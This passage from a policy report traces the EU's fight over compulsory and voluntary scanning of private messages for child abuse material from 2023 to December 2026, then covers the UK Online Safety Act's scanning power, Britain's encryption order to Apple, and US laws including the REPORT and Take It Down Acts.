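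The lawyers were predicting what the Court would do, because it had never ruled on compulsory scanning of messages, since no member state had introduced any. The Court had also held that governments have a duty to act effectively against crimes against children, and that storing internet addresses may be the only way to investigate some abuse online. But governments that already disliked the proposal now had their own institution's lawyers on their side. The lawyers also suggested that any orders covering private messages should apply only to people whom there were reasonable grounds to connect, at least indirectly, with child abuse.

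### Campaigners, scientists and survivors

Outside the institutions, both sides had organised quickly. Opponents published their first joint statement the day after the proposal (Article 19, *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation*, 2022). In June, 73 organisations wrote to the Commission asking it to withdraw the proposal (Statewatch, *European Commission must withdraw new law to uphold online privacy*, 2022). European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil and human rights groups, coordinated the letter. More than 70 children's rights organisations signed a letter in support of the proposal (Pingen, *New Controversies around Proposal to Combat Child Sexual Abuse Online*, 2022). The numbers were almost equal, so neither side could claim to speak for civil society as a whole.

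On 4 July 2023 more than 300 scientists wrote to EU lawmakers. According to EDRi's *Hundreds of scientists warn against EU's proposed CSA Regulation* (2023), their main concern was that large-scale scanning would harm democracy by making people afraid to speak freely. The scientists also repeated the warning from the Apple dispute about forged matches, and added that an attacker could produce them without seeing the list.

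The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs its own detection tools, answered that it had used many of the criticised technologies for more than ten years and had got millions of images and videos taken down. It compared forged pictures to false alarms phoned in to the fire service, which nobody treats as a reason to shut the service down. The comparison works reasonably well for hash matching but less well for classifiers, which make errors even when nobody acts maliciously.

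The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abusers recorded the abuse, had a different complaint. They wrote in *We Are Those Children* that, as far as they could tell, the scientists had not consulted survivors. The criticism hurt the scientists politically, though it had no bearing on whether they were right about the technology. Their letter dealt with the risks of scanning, while the survivors could describe from their own lives the harm done without it.

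### The investigation into Thorn

On 25 September 2023, *Le Monde*, Balkan Insight and other European outlets published a joint investigation into the proposal's supporters, based on interviews, leaks and freedom-of-information requests. Some of the requests succeeded only after the European Ombudsman intervened. A version of the investigation, *The EU Fight Against Child Pornography Stokes Fears of Widespread Online Surveillance*, is on the European Press Prize website.

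The reporters concentrated on Thorn. The EU's lobbying register listed it as a charity, but its customers included police forces and platforms. The US Department of Homeland Security had spent $4.3 million on licences since 2018. In 2022 Thorn paid the lobbying firm FGS Global more than €600,000. Its co-founder, the actor Ashton Kutcher, had joined a video call with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in November 2020. Days before the proposal came out, Johansson wrote to Thorn's director that Thorn had "helped provide evidence" for the draft. Days afterwards, Thorn offered the Commission its expertise in building the EU Centre's database. When the reporters asked for a policy paper Thorn had sent, the Commission refused to release it because Thorn said publication would harm its commercial interests.

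The Commission also had links to organisations other than Thorn. A senior Commission official who had helped draft the proposal was an unpaid board member of WeProtect Global Alliance, an organisation that governments had founded to fight online abuse. The Commission had given WeProtect almost €1 million. The Brave Movement, a survivors' campaign that started a few weeks before the proposal, had received $10.3 million from the Oak Foundation, a charity that also funded Thorn. Brave hired a campaign manager who had helped promote the proposal as an intern in Johansson's department.

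The reporters' evidence showed only that the Commission had worked closely with organisations that wanted the proposed law, and that one of these stood to make money from it. They did not accuse anyone of acting illegally. Foundations often pay for campaigns, and officials have to talk to people who know the subject. A foundation had paid to organise survivors' support, but that did not make the support less sincere.

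The most telling discovery for the argument about scanning itself was in the minutes of a July 2022 meeting between Europol and the head of the Commission's home affairs department. Europol suggested that "other crime areas" would benefit from detection too. The Commission official expressed understanding but urged realism, given how sensitive the proposal was. Opponents had always warned that scanning would spread beyond child abuse, and now they could show that the EU's own police agency had suggested this two months after the proposal. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EDPS, told the reporters that using the technology more widely would be "crossing the Rubicon" towards mass surveillance.

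Juan Fernando López Aguilar, the Spanish Social Democrat who chaired the Parliament's civil liberties committee, wrote to Johansson asking for an explanation. Johansson (2023) replied that the Commission had consulted widely for two years, including with privacy groups, and that the article made ordinary consultation look like a conspiracy and damaged the legitimacy of survivors. She wrote that the proposal favoured no technology, and that those who would gain if it failed were abusers and perhaps the big technology companies, which spent more than €100 million a year on lobbying.

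Some of Johansson's defence was fair. Commission staff had met privacy groups, although EDRi complained that she had never done so herself. But the €100 million covered the companies' lobbying on all EU digital policy, not just this proposal. She also acknowledged that the law's obligations "will create a demand for such technologies". That was the reporters' point about Thorn's interest, since a larger market could benefit Thorn even if the law favoured no particular product.

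Members of the committee questioned Johansson on 25 October. Table.Media's *Ylva Johansson enrages deputies* (2023) reported that she was unable or unwilling to refute the accusations, which by then also concerned a set of advertisements.

### The advertisements on X

In September 2023 Johansson's department paid for posts on X, formerly Twitter, to promote the proposal. An independent researcher published details of the campaign on 12 October. According to Article 19's open letter *Concerns that Commission is giving privileged access to AI industry* (2023), members of the Parliament and the public criticised the advertisements as emotionally manipulative and misleading. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the liberal group, was among those who raised the matter.

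The legal problem came from how the department had chosen its audience. noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, the lawyer whose earlier case had produced the 2015 ruling, said the campaign aimed to change opinion in the Netherlands, where the government had doubts. The department had excluded users whose interests matched keywords including "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian". In noyb's view, this left an audience of liberal and left-wing users. EU law gives special protection to data about political opinions and religious beliefs, and generally requires explicit consent for this kind of use. noyb complained to the EDPS on 16 November (Euronews, 2023).

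According to noyb's *C073-01 European Commission*, the EDPS ruled on 13 December 2024 that the Commission had processed the data illegally. He issued a reprimand rather than a fine because the Commission had already stopped. A Commission spokesperson said it took note of the decision, according to Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024).

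The ruling came more than a year after the Parliament settled its position, so it could not have affected that position. The disclosure in October 2023 probably had some effect. The Commission was asking Europeans to trust that it would strictly limit searches of their private messages, and its own staff had used data about people's political views without a legal basis to help make the case.

### Parliament's position of November 2023

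The civil liberties committee approved its report on 14 November 2023, three weeks after Johansson's hearing, by 51 votes to 2, with one abstention. Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's legislation, lists Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the centre-right European People's Party, as the report's drafter. Under the new text, a judge could order a search only after other measures had failed, and only where there were reasonable grounds to suspect a link with abuse material. RPC's *Reduced scanning obligations proposed for interpersonal communications services* explains that the amendments also exempted end-to-end encrypted messages from detection orders and ruled out any general duty to monitor users.

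Zarzalejos had initially supported the Commission's proposal. The reporters who investigated Thorn obtained a strategy note in which the Brave Movement recorded that he had asked for "strong survivors' mobilisation" in Germany and other key countries. But his party held only about a quarter of the seats, and objections came from several other political groups. López Aguilar was a Social Democrat, in 't Veld sat with the liberals, and Patrick Breyer, of the German Pirate Party, sat with the Greens. After the hearing, Breyer announced a complaint to the Ombudsman and said that the Parliament's lawyers were considering action against the Commission.

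The Council's lawyers had already shown what a compromise could look like. Limiting orders to suspects met the civil-liberties coalition's main demand. The child-safety side still had a law that made companies assess and reduce risks, created the EU Centre and allowed compulsory searches in some cases. Members who wanted wider scanning could also reason that a broader law might not survive in court. The Thorn affair probably made it easier to abandon the Commission's text, but the replacement followed legal advice given five months before the affair.

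The European committee wrote its doubts into the text, whereas the US Senate Judiciary Committee had approved EARN IT despite similar doubts and left the disagreements for later. Breyer and his allies now had a formal position that the Parliament would defend in negotiations with governments, while opponents of EARN IT could only hope that the bill would never reach the floor. *The dangers of the May 2024 Council of the EU compromise proposal*, signed by encryption campaigners, still praised the Parliament's position the following spring.

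The Council's lawyers had pointed out that, under the Commission's version, offenders could avoid a detection order on one service by moving to another. The Parliament's compromise had the same weakness, and its permanent exemption for encrypted services made it clear which services offenders could move to. Police with good grounds to suspect a man of trading abuse images on WhatsApp, for example, could not have used a detection order to search his messages there.

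The Parliament could not open trilogues until the Council also had a position, and opposition from a few key governments had stalled the Council's talks. The interim regulation would expire in less than nine months.

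## The EU moves from compulsory to voluntary scanning, 2024 to December 2026

The Parliament agreed its position on the permanent law in November 2023. The Council, where the governments vote, took two more years to agree its own. In April 2024 the two institutions moved the expiry date of the interim regulation, which lets companies choose to scan, from August 2024 to 3 April 2026. That removed the immediate pressure to finish the permanent law.

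### The blocking minority

The Council passes a law like this one by qualified majority. At least 15 of the 27 governments must vote for it, and together they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing over 35% of the population can therefore block it by voting against it or abstaining, because only votes in favour count towards the thresholds. Often there is no vote, because the presidency, which passes to another member state every six months, asks governments for their positions beforehand and drops the text if too few support it.

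EDRi's *Chat Control is in the final stretch* (2026) names Poland, Czechia and the Netherlands as leaders of the governments that opposed compulsory scanning. Those three have about 15% of the EU's population. Germany, with almost 19%, brought them to about a third, so they needed only one or two more small states to form a blocking minority. Even Italy, with 13%, could not have made up for Germany's absence.

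The governments that wanted compulsory scanning could also block any text they thought too weak, so for years neither side could pass its own law.

### Four presidencies try, 2024 to 2025

EDRi counts seven presidencies in a row that failed to find a majority. Belgium, the fifth, tried in the first half of 2024 to get around the encryption problem by having apps ask users to consent to scanning of the pictures, videos and links they sent. Users who refused could send only text. The scanning would happen on the phone before encryption, which made it client-side scanning. Critics replied that people haven't really consented if refusing means losing an ordinary function of their phone. Belgium planned to put the text to the governments' ambassadors in June 2024 but withdrew it because it lacked a majority.

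Hungary then limited compulsory scanning to known images, which met the objection about false alarms. But encrypted services would still have had to scan on users' phones, and in October 2024 the Dutch government declined to support the text after its intelligence service warned about the security risk.

Poland, an opponent of compulsory scanning, took over the Council presidency in January 2025 and proposed to keep scanning voluntary and make the interim rules permanent. Governments that wanted stricter rules rejected the proposal. Denmark took over in July, proposed compulsory scanning again, including on encrypted services, and aimed for a vote in October.

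### The campaign of summer 2025 and Germany's refusal

In August 2025 a Danish software developer put up a website called Fight Chat Control. Its current front page, *Stop EU Chat Control*, offers to show visitors where their government and each member of the European Parliament stand and to help them contact their representatives "in minutes". This approach suited the Council's rules, because campaigning in a few national capitals might sway a blocking minority, which a campaign in Brussels could not do.

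On 9 September more than 500 scientists published an open letter making the technical case against the Danish proposal, which Breyer quotes in *‘Danger to Democracy’*. They wrote that scanning on the device "inherently undermines" the protection of end-to-end encryption, whatever the technology, and that no machine-learning algorithm could detect unknown abuse images without a large number of errors. The encryption objection applied whatever the error rate, while the objection about errors applied only to scanning for unknown images, which Denmark had put back into the proposal.

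Germany's opposition settled the matter on 8 October. Its justice minister, the Social Democrat Stefanie Hubig, said that scanning chats without suspicion must be taboo in a state under the rule of law. Jens Spahn, who led the conservatives in the German parliament, compared such scanning to opening everybody's letters as a precaution. Denmark lost any prospect of a majority and gave up compulsory scanning at the end of the month.

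The news site netzpolitik.org headlined its report on the decision "protest works". The campaign probably helped, because ministers had to answer for the proposal in public a few days before a vote that few Germans would otherwise have noticed. But the previous German government had also objected to scanning encrypted messages, and the Council's lawyers had warned in 2023 that the orders would probably fail in court. The emails seem to have made it harder for Germany to bargain away its existing reluctance in a closed meeting.

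### The Council's mandate without compulsory scanning

On 26 November 2025 the member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate. It would require services to assess the risk that offenders use them, and let national authorities order services to remove or block child sexual abuse material (Pingen 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). It would also set up an EU Centre. The mandate dropped detection orders and would make permanent the exception that allows voluntary scanning.

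Italy, Czechia, Poland and the Netherlands still did not support the text, according to TechRadar's *A disaster waiting to happen*. Together they have about 28% of the EU's population, which is not enough to block it. With Germany they would have had about 46%, enough to do so. Germany had ruled out compulsory scanning without suspicion, but it accepted voluntary scanning, which also searches people who are not under suspicion.

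Privacy groups were divided over how much they had won. TechRadar's *Chat Control "brings high risks to society" say privacy experts* (2025) reports that they first called Denmark's retreat a victory, but 18 academics then warned that scanning might become compulsory "through the backdoor". Their argument was roughly that the text obliged risky services to reduce their risk, and scanning would be the easiest way to show they were doing so. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025), a running digest of the dispute, quotes a critic who called this an indirect system of pressure. The objection was reasonable against the November text, but it lost some force in June 2026, when the presidency considered dropping the risk categories that the pressure depended on.

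The Commission was unhappy for the opposite reason. Magnus Brunner, who had succeeded Ylva Johansson as commissioner for home affairs, told the Parliament's civil liberties committee on 4 December that the mandate disappointed him and that he preferred the Parliament's version (Paulic, 2025, in *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*). His preference makes sense because the Parliament's text included compulsory orders, though only a judge could issue them and only against suspects.

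The three institutions entered the first trilogue on 9 December disagreeing about both whether searches should be compulsory and who should be searched. The Commission had proposed to oblige services to search all their users, while the Parliament wanted to oblige them to search only suspects. The Council wanted to let any company search all its users without obliging it to. Its version would compel companies least, but it could still expose far more people to a search than the Parliament's.

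Children's organisations could accept losing compulsory orders if they got certainty in exchange. In December 2025, Eurochild circulated an appeal from an alliance that wanted voluntary scanning made permanent, which was the main thing the Council now offered.

### March 2026

On 19 December 2025, when the interim regulation had four months left, the Commission proposed extending it by two years, to 3 April 2028. The governments accepted the proposal almost unchanged on 28 January 2026. In February, EDRi and 39 other organisations asked the Parliament to refuse any extension, in EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026).

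At first, the Parliament offered only an extension to August 2027 with a narrower scope, which it proposed on 11 March. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council met on 12 and 16 March but could not agree.

Ten days later the full Parliament voted again. According to Breyer in Tsai's digest, members first voted by a majority of one to remove the automated assessment of unknown photos and chat texts, leaving only the matching of known images. They then rejected the remaining text by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The interim regulation lapsed after 3 April.

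The totals do not show why 311 members voted no. Some opposed any scanning of private messages, and others may have thought the reduced text was not worth passing. If so, members who disagreed completely about scanning together ended even the hash matching that most of them might have accepted. The Council shares the responsibility, because it turned down a shorter and narrower extension on 16 March and had no extension at all by April.

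### Four months without a legal basis

From 4 April to 30 July 2026, companies had no exception from the EU's confidentiality rules for scanning private messages, unless a member state had passed its own. During the first gap, in 2020 and 2021, Facebook stopped scanning and reports about the EU fell by more than half. This time at least some companies continued. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, wrote in June that the scanning had been illegal since April at the latest and that big technology companies were continuing anyway, and pointed to a public statement by Google. EDRi wrote in August that scanning would "likely be back soon", which implies that other companies had paused.

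The effect on reports to the police is much less clear than it was in 2021. NCMEC publishes its totals by calendar year, so its 2026 figures are not due until 2027. The new law will not provide the missing data either. It requires companies to publish how much abuse they find, how many users complain and how often their tools make mistakes, but only for scanning it covers, and it does not cover the scanning done in those four months.

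In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note to the ambassadors dated 22 June, the presidency wrote that the gap "jeopardises the protection of children from online child sexual abuse". It did not estimate how many reports had been lost. The claim is plausible, given what happened in 2021, but the loss may have been small if the largest companies kept scanning.

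Evidence from the years when scanning was lawful could not settle the matter either. In its 2025 evaluation, the Commission could count reports and errors, but it did not settle whether scanning led to convictions or whether it was proportionate. It also could not show how many of the cases the police would have discovered without scanning, a figure that both sides would need. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft cited this uncertainty against the permanent law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*.

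The preamble of the law that revived voluntary scanning includes both sides' points without weighing them. According to the European Parliament text, voluntary scanning has "a valuable role in enabling the identification and rescue of victims". The next paragraph acknowledges that scanning interferes with all users' privacy, and that it breaches confidentiality when it amounts to permanent and indiscriminate monitoring of everyone. Elsewhere, the law specifies that it does not stop a company that has reported abuse from asking the police to acknowledge the report, a sign of how little companies hear back.

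### How 314 votes lost to 276

Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, a rejection by the Parliament does not automatically end a proposal. The vote of 26 March closed the Parliament's first reading. The Parliament asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal, but the Commission did not. The Council could then adopt its own position and send the proposal back to the Parliament for a second reading.

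It had never done so after the Parliament had rejected a proposal in these circumstances, and the Cypriot presidency called the step "without precedent" in its note of 22 June. The Parliament's own president, Roberta Metsola of the European People's Party, had encouraged it. On 18 June she told the heads of government that it was time to move on with the interim regulation and seek agreement at second reading.

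The presidency warned the ambassadors of two risks. The Parliament might reject the text again or add amendments that the governments could not accept. And passing the temporary law might make the permanent one harder to pass, because members who would tolerate scanning for a limited period would have less reason to compromise on making it permanent. Officials also had to turn the whole text of the 2021 regulation into a new one, because a law that has expired cannot be extended.

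The Council adopted the new text on 2 July by written procedure, in which governments vote without meeting. The European People's Party then secured an urgent procedure in the Parliament, which bypassed the civil liberties committee. This put the vote on 9 July, in the last session before the summer break, which many members miss.

At first reading, a proposal passes if more members vote for it than against it. At second reading, the Council's text becomes law unless a majority of all members, present or not, votes to reject or change it. The Parliament has 720 seats, so opponents needed 361 votes, and an absence had the same effect as a vote for the text and against every amendment. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) gives the threshold as 360, which would not have changed any of the results.

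| Vote on 9 July 2026 | Votes in favour | Distance from 361 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the Council's text | 314 | 47 short | Failed |
| Allow scanning only of specific suspects | 322 | 39 short | Failed |
| Forbid scanning for new images | 345 | 16 short | Failed |
| Forbid scanning for grooming | 346 | 15 short | Failed |
| Exclude encrypted chats, first amendment | 369 | 8 over | Passed |
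| Exclude encrypted chats, second amendment | 362 | 1 over | Passed |
| Reject the text as amended | 276 | 85 short | Failed |

In July, 314 members of the European Parliament voted to reject the text, 276 voted against rejecting it and 17 abstained, according to the Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The 314 votes were not enough to stop the law from coming back, although 311 had been enough to end it in March.

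By EDRi's count, 112 members did not vote. If they had split in the same proportions as the 607 who took part, about 58 would have voted to reject, bringing the total to 372 and carrying the motion. This is uncertain, because the absentees may have differed from the members who came. But opponents needed only 47 of the 112, about four in ten, so the choice of date probably decided the outcome.

Opponents had more success on encryption. The two amendments that passed excluded from the law any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" cover a photo on a phone that the app is about to encrypt, so the clause also rules out client-side scanning under this law. Companies do not scan such messages now, which is why Breyer called the exemption symbolic. It is also why the amendments could pass, since members who wanted Google to keep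 matching images in Gmail gave up nothing by supporting them.

A second vote on rejection followed the amendments, and this time opponents lost even on a simple count, by 276 to 286 with 30 abstentions. The protection for encryption may have satisfied some of those who had voted to reject an hour earlier.

The changed text received the required Commission opinion and Council consent within two weeks. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported the final approval on 23 July. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 has applied since 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028. The Council had refused a narrower law lasting until August 2027 and got a broader one lasting eight months longer, in exchange for accepting an exemption that did not burden companies.

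EDRi nevertheless called the vote a triumph. More than half of the members who voted had opposed scanning without suspicion, and the permanent law will need an ordinary majority, so negotiators now know that there is no majority for such scanning. This reasoning holds as long as the permanent law passes at first reading. If the Parliament closes its first reading and the Council then adopts a different text, the 361-vote rule will apply again.

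### What the permanent law contains so far

By the summer of 2026, negotiators had settled most of the CSA Regulation. The presidency's note of 22 June lists provisional agreement on reporting duties, penalties and nearly everything about the EU Centre, which would have a fundamental rights officer and a forum for victims. The Centre would not forward or keep obviously unfounded reports. Services would choose their own ways of reducing risk. EDRi wrote in August that the age verification provisions had also been removed.

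Two accounts of the agreement differ on whether the law covers encrypted communications, and the difference later mattered. Meister read a presidency paper of 26 May as saying that the institutions had provisionally agreed to take encrypted content out of the law, and concluded that client-side scanning was probably excluded too. According to the note of 22 June, encrypted communications stay within the law's scope, but the law creates no obligation to decrypt them or give anyone access to them, and it does not weaken or circumvent security measures.

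The law's exception for voluntary scanning can cover encrypted chats only if the law applies to them. If it does so without imposing a duty, a company that chose to scan photos on the phone, as Apple once planned to, could argue that the exception applied because nobody had forced it to scan.

### Targeted searches, judges and "search plans"

The main dispute is over detecting abuse in unencrypted private messages. The Parliament would allow searches only if they target particular users, have a judge's prior approval, and look for known material. The Council wants companies to keep searching voluntarily. Within the Council, at least nine governments want these searches to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November described in the anoni.net digest. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. France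 and Hungary called grooming a red line. France also argued that the governments had already made their concession by giving up the scanning of encrypted content.

*EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that in the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, the Council insisted that companies should not find less abuse material than they do now. A search limited to named users would very likely find less. Governments also doubted in June that targeted orders would be useful in practice, since police who already suspect someone can demand that person's data from the company and read it themselves.

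This second point is stronger than it looks. If targeted orders add little to the powers police already have, the main effect of the Parliament's plan would be to replace the search that produces suspects in the first place. Spain's representative argued for detection more bluntly, telling the other governments that civil-society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That evidence is less relevant to the dispute over private messages, because much of TikTok is public.

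The Parliament's argument is a legal one. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech member who negotiates for the Greens, says that a text allowing mass surveillance would not survive in court. The Council's own lawyers lean toward the same view. According to Meister, they rejected the presidency's spring proposal because it still involved a general search of people's communications, even though the searches would be voluntary, but they saw no problem with voluntary searches of public content. Their objection to voluntary searches of communications went further than their 2023 opinion, which dealt with compulsory orders. The legal argument's weak point is that the Court of Justice has still not ruled on the question, and voluntary scanning has been lawful in the EU for most of the past five years without a judgment against it.

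As a compromise, the presidency proposed that companies searching private content, by choice or under an order, have a "search plan" describing their technology and their safeguards against error. Searches could target "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. According to a paper of 23 September that Rudl saw, the German negotiators opposed the idea because they did not know what a search plan was. The words "where possible" would let companies decide whether to meet the Parliament's main demand. At the September meeting, negotiators agreed only on the EU Centre's tasks.

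Governments' positions have changed less than their public statements suggest. Meister's leaked minutes from June show Germany arguing for broad voluntary scanning, while Italy, Poland and Austria remained critical of any scanning by companies.

### The last days before 8 December

Ireland took over the presidency in July 2026 and wanted to finish the law before its term ended, and children's groups pressed it to do so. The Children's Rights Alliance, an Irish network, asked it to secure lasting rules while balancing them with online privacy (Murphy, 2026, in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*). On 2 December the Internet Watch Foundation told the Irish government that "children's safety online is at risk" unless the institutions agreed "without delay", according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law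 before end*. These organisations were understandably worried, having already seen scanning lose its legal basis twice. But the immediate danger was smaller than in March, because voluntary scanning now has a legal basis until April 2028 whatever happens in December.

According to the cable of 18 November, the presidency had reached compromises with Javier Zarzalejos, the Parliament's lead negotiator, but the negotiators for the other political groups would not support them. The presidency called those negotiators hardline and considered taking the talks to the group leaders instead. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) compares the idea with Metsola's manoeuvre in the summer. Gregorová said the idea worried her. The presidency denied having contacted the leaders, according to the French news service Contexte, which first published the cable.

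On 1 December Contexte published another leak, dated 27 November. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in it the Irish presidency proposed to drop the express protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies might then scan messages on the device before encrypting them. The text would still not oblige anyone to do so, and most encrypted services have said they don't want to. But the permanent law would lack the protection that Parliament had added to the interim law in July with 369 and 362 votes, the only passage for which it had shown it could find an absolute majority.

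The same package combined permanent voluntary scanning with wider detection orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, saying that having both mass surveillance and targeted measures is not a compromise between the two. His description of the bargain is accurate, because the Parliament had offered targeted orders as a replacement for general scanning, and the presidency proposed to keep general scanning alongside the orders.

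Opponents used the same methods as in 2025. Nearly 600 scientists signed the open letter that Breyer publicised on the eve of the ambassadors' meeting. The alliance Chatkontrolle Stoppen wrote to Hubig, the minister who had spoken against scanning the year before, to remind her of that promise. It complained that Germany's conservative-run interior ministry was now arguing in Brussels for voluntary scanning without suspicion. The president of the Bar Association, Stefan von Raumer, rejected the main defence of the Council's position, arguing that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become lawful because companies carry it out voluntarily.

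The ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the final round, but no result appears to have become public by 6 December. The seventh trilogue is due on 8 December, and campaigners on both sides have treated it as possibly the last. If the negotiators fail, Lithuania will take over the file on 1 January 2027, and companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the interim regulation until 3 April 2028.

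## Laws and lawsuits in the US and the UK after EARN IT stalled, 2022 to 2026

In September 2023 the British Parliament passed a law that lets a regulator order companies to scan private messages, something EU governments could not agree on. The regulator does not appear to have issued such an order yet. In the United States, where EARN IT never reached a Senate vote, child-safety groups won two narrower laws and then had more success against platforms in state courts.

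### Britain's scanning power

Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material in public posts or private messages. For terrorist content, the power covers only public posts. Ofcom can also order a company to do its best to develop or obtain suitable technology. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must commission an expert report on the service, send the company a warning notice, and consider the effect on privacy and whether something less intrusive would work. No judge has to approve the order beforehand, whereas the EU's proposed detection orders would have needed approval from a court or an independent body.

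The government had started arguing for such powers before the bill reached Parliament. In January 2022 a campaign called No Place to Hide urged Meta not to encrypt its messaging services until it could show that children would be safe. Charities including Barnardo's fronted the campaign, but the Home Office paid for it and had hired the advertising agency M&C Saatchi for more than £500,000. *Rolling Stone* revealed plans for a stunt in which a child and an adult would sit in a glass box that slowly turned opaque. Within days the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, responded that encryption also protects children by keeping criminals away from their pictures and location.

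The messaging companies got more leverage from threatening to give up the British market than from advertisements. In February 2023 Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, said the service would leave Britain rather than weaken its encryption. The next month WhatsApp's Will Cathcart said he would rather see Britain block the app, and pointed out that only about 2% of its users were there. The threats were believable because a scanner on British phones would also have searched messages from people abroad, so the companies would have had to weaken their product for everybody to keep a small market.

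On 6 September 2023 Lord Parkinson, a junior minister, told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only where this was "technically feasible" and where the technology met minimum standards of accuracy. Newspapers reported a retreat and Signal welcomed the statement, but ministers insisted that nothing had changed, and the wording of the power was the same as before. Parkinson also left open what counts as feasible. Apple had already designed a scanner that would have worked with encrypted storage, and anyone who considers client-side scanning compatible with encryption could call the technology feasible today. The companies gained a delay and a ministerial statement that they could quote to a future minister.

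The delay has been long. Ofcom consulted on accuracy standards in December 2024 and sent its final advice to the government in May 2026, along with guidance for companies. Ofcom can't order anyone to use a product until the minister approves the standards and someone accredits the product against them. The meaning of "technology" was also in dispute. Ofcom's *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses* records that Cyacomb, a Scottish maker of detection tools, suggested accrediting hash matching in general instead of each product. That would be quicker, but hash functions differ widely in how often they fail, as researchers found when they tested Apple's.

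Ofcom has done more about public content. Its codes of practice, in force since March 2025, recommend hash matching for publicly shared images on large services and on risky file-sharing services of any size. Companies must follow the codes or do something equally effective. British child-safety groups have therefore won nearly compulsory scanning of public content, where few people object to it.

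### The secret order to Apple

The British government also sought access to encrypted storage under a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Act lets the Home Secretary issue a "technical capability notice", which requires a company to keep its systems able to comply with warrants. *The Washington Post* reported on 7 February 2025 that Apple had received one concerning Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud. FIPR, a British think tank on internet policy, describes a blanket order covering Apple's users worldwide in its *Explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025). A company that receives a notice is legally barred from revealing it, even to the US Congress.

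Apple withdrew the setting for new British users later that month. This gave the government much of what it wanted at home, because Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts and can open them when it receives a lawful request. It did not satisfy the order, which applied worldwide. Existing users would have to turn the setting off, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, which explains the campaign group's legal case against the order.

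The notice demanded access under warrant, not a search of every account for abuse images, so it was closer to the stored-data access that the Carnegie group had thought worth discussing in 2019. But that group had wanted police to need physical possession of the phone, whereas the notice would have required Apple to remain able to open any account remotely.

American officials objected on behalf of American users, and on 19 August 2025 the US government announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Within weeks Britain issued another notice, this time reportedly limited to British users' data. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* describes these events. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ended Apple's first case in October. In August 2026 the tribunal notified Liberty (2026), a British civil-liberties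 group, that Apple had made a second complaint, challenging the Home Secretary's power to issue these notices.

The order was secret, so child-protection charities could not have campaigned for it. British customers lost the encryption, but the order did not make Apple search for anything, and Apple still does not scan their photos.

### The two US laws that passed

The REPORT Act, sponsored by Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn, passed the Senate by unanimous consent and became law in May 2024. Companies already had to report abuse images to the CyberTipline, and the Act requires them to also report online enticement and child sex trafficking that they know of on their services. They still don't have to search for any of it. Companies must keep the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days, which gives overstretched police more time to get a warrant. The maximum fine for a first failure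 to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest services. The Act also protects people who report abuse images of themselves as children, so reporting to NCMEC no longer carries the kind of legal risk that Anderson had complained about in Britain.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including those made with AI, without the consent of the person shown. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request from that person, and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal rules. In practice, finding identical copies means hash matching, so Congress has come close to requiring it, though only after a victim complains and only for the image in the complaint.

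Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act. The first lady campaigned for it, and Meta, TikTok and Snap supported it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology opposed its removal rules, partly because the Act has no penalty for false requests and no procedure for challenging one. A platform with 48 hours to decide may delete whatever someone complains about. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make publishing nonconsensual intimate images a crime, also objected to the removal rules. The president added to concerns about misuse when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online. The Act also has no exemption for encrypted services. Even so, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by 409 votes to 2.

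### The Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in February 2022, the same month EARN IT was reintroduced. KOSA would require platforms to have stronger default settings for minors and impose a "duty of care" requiring them to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent listed harms to minors, including sexual exploitation, eating disorders and compulsive use. Parents whose children had died after online bullying, sextortion or drug sales became its most effective lobbyists.

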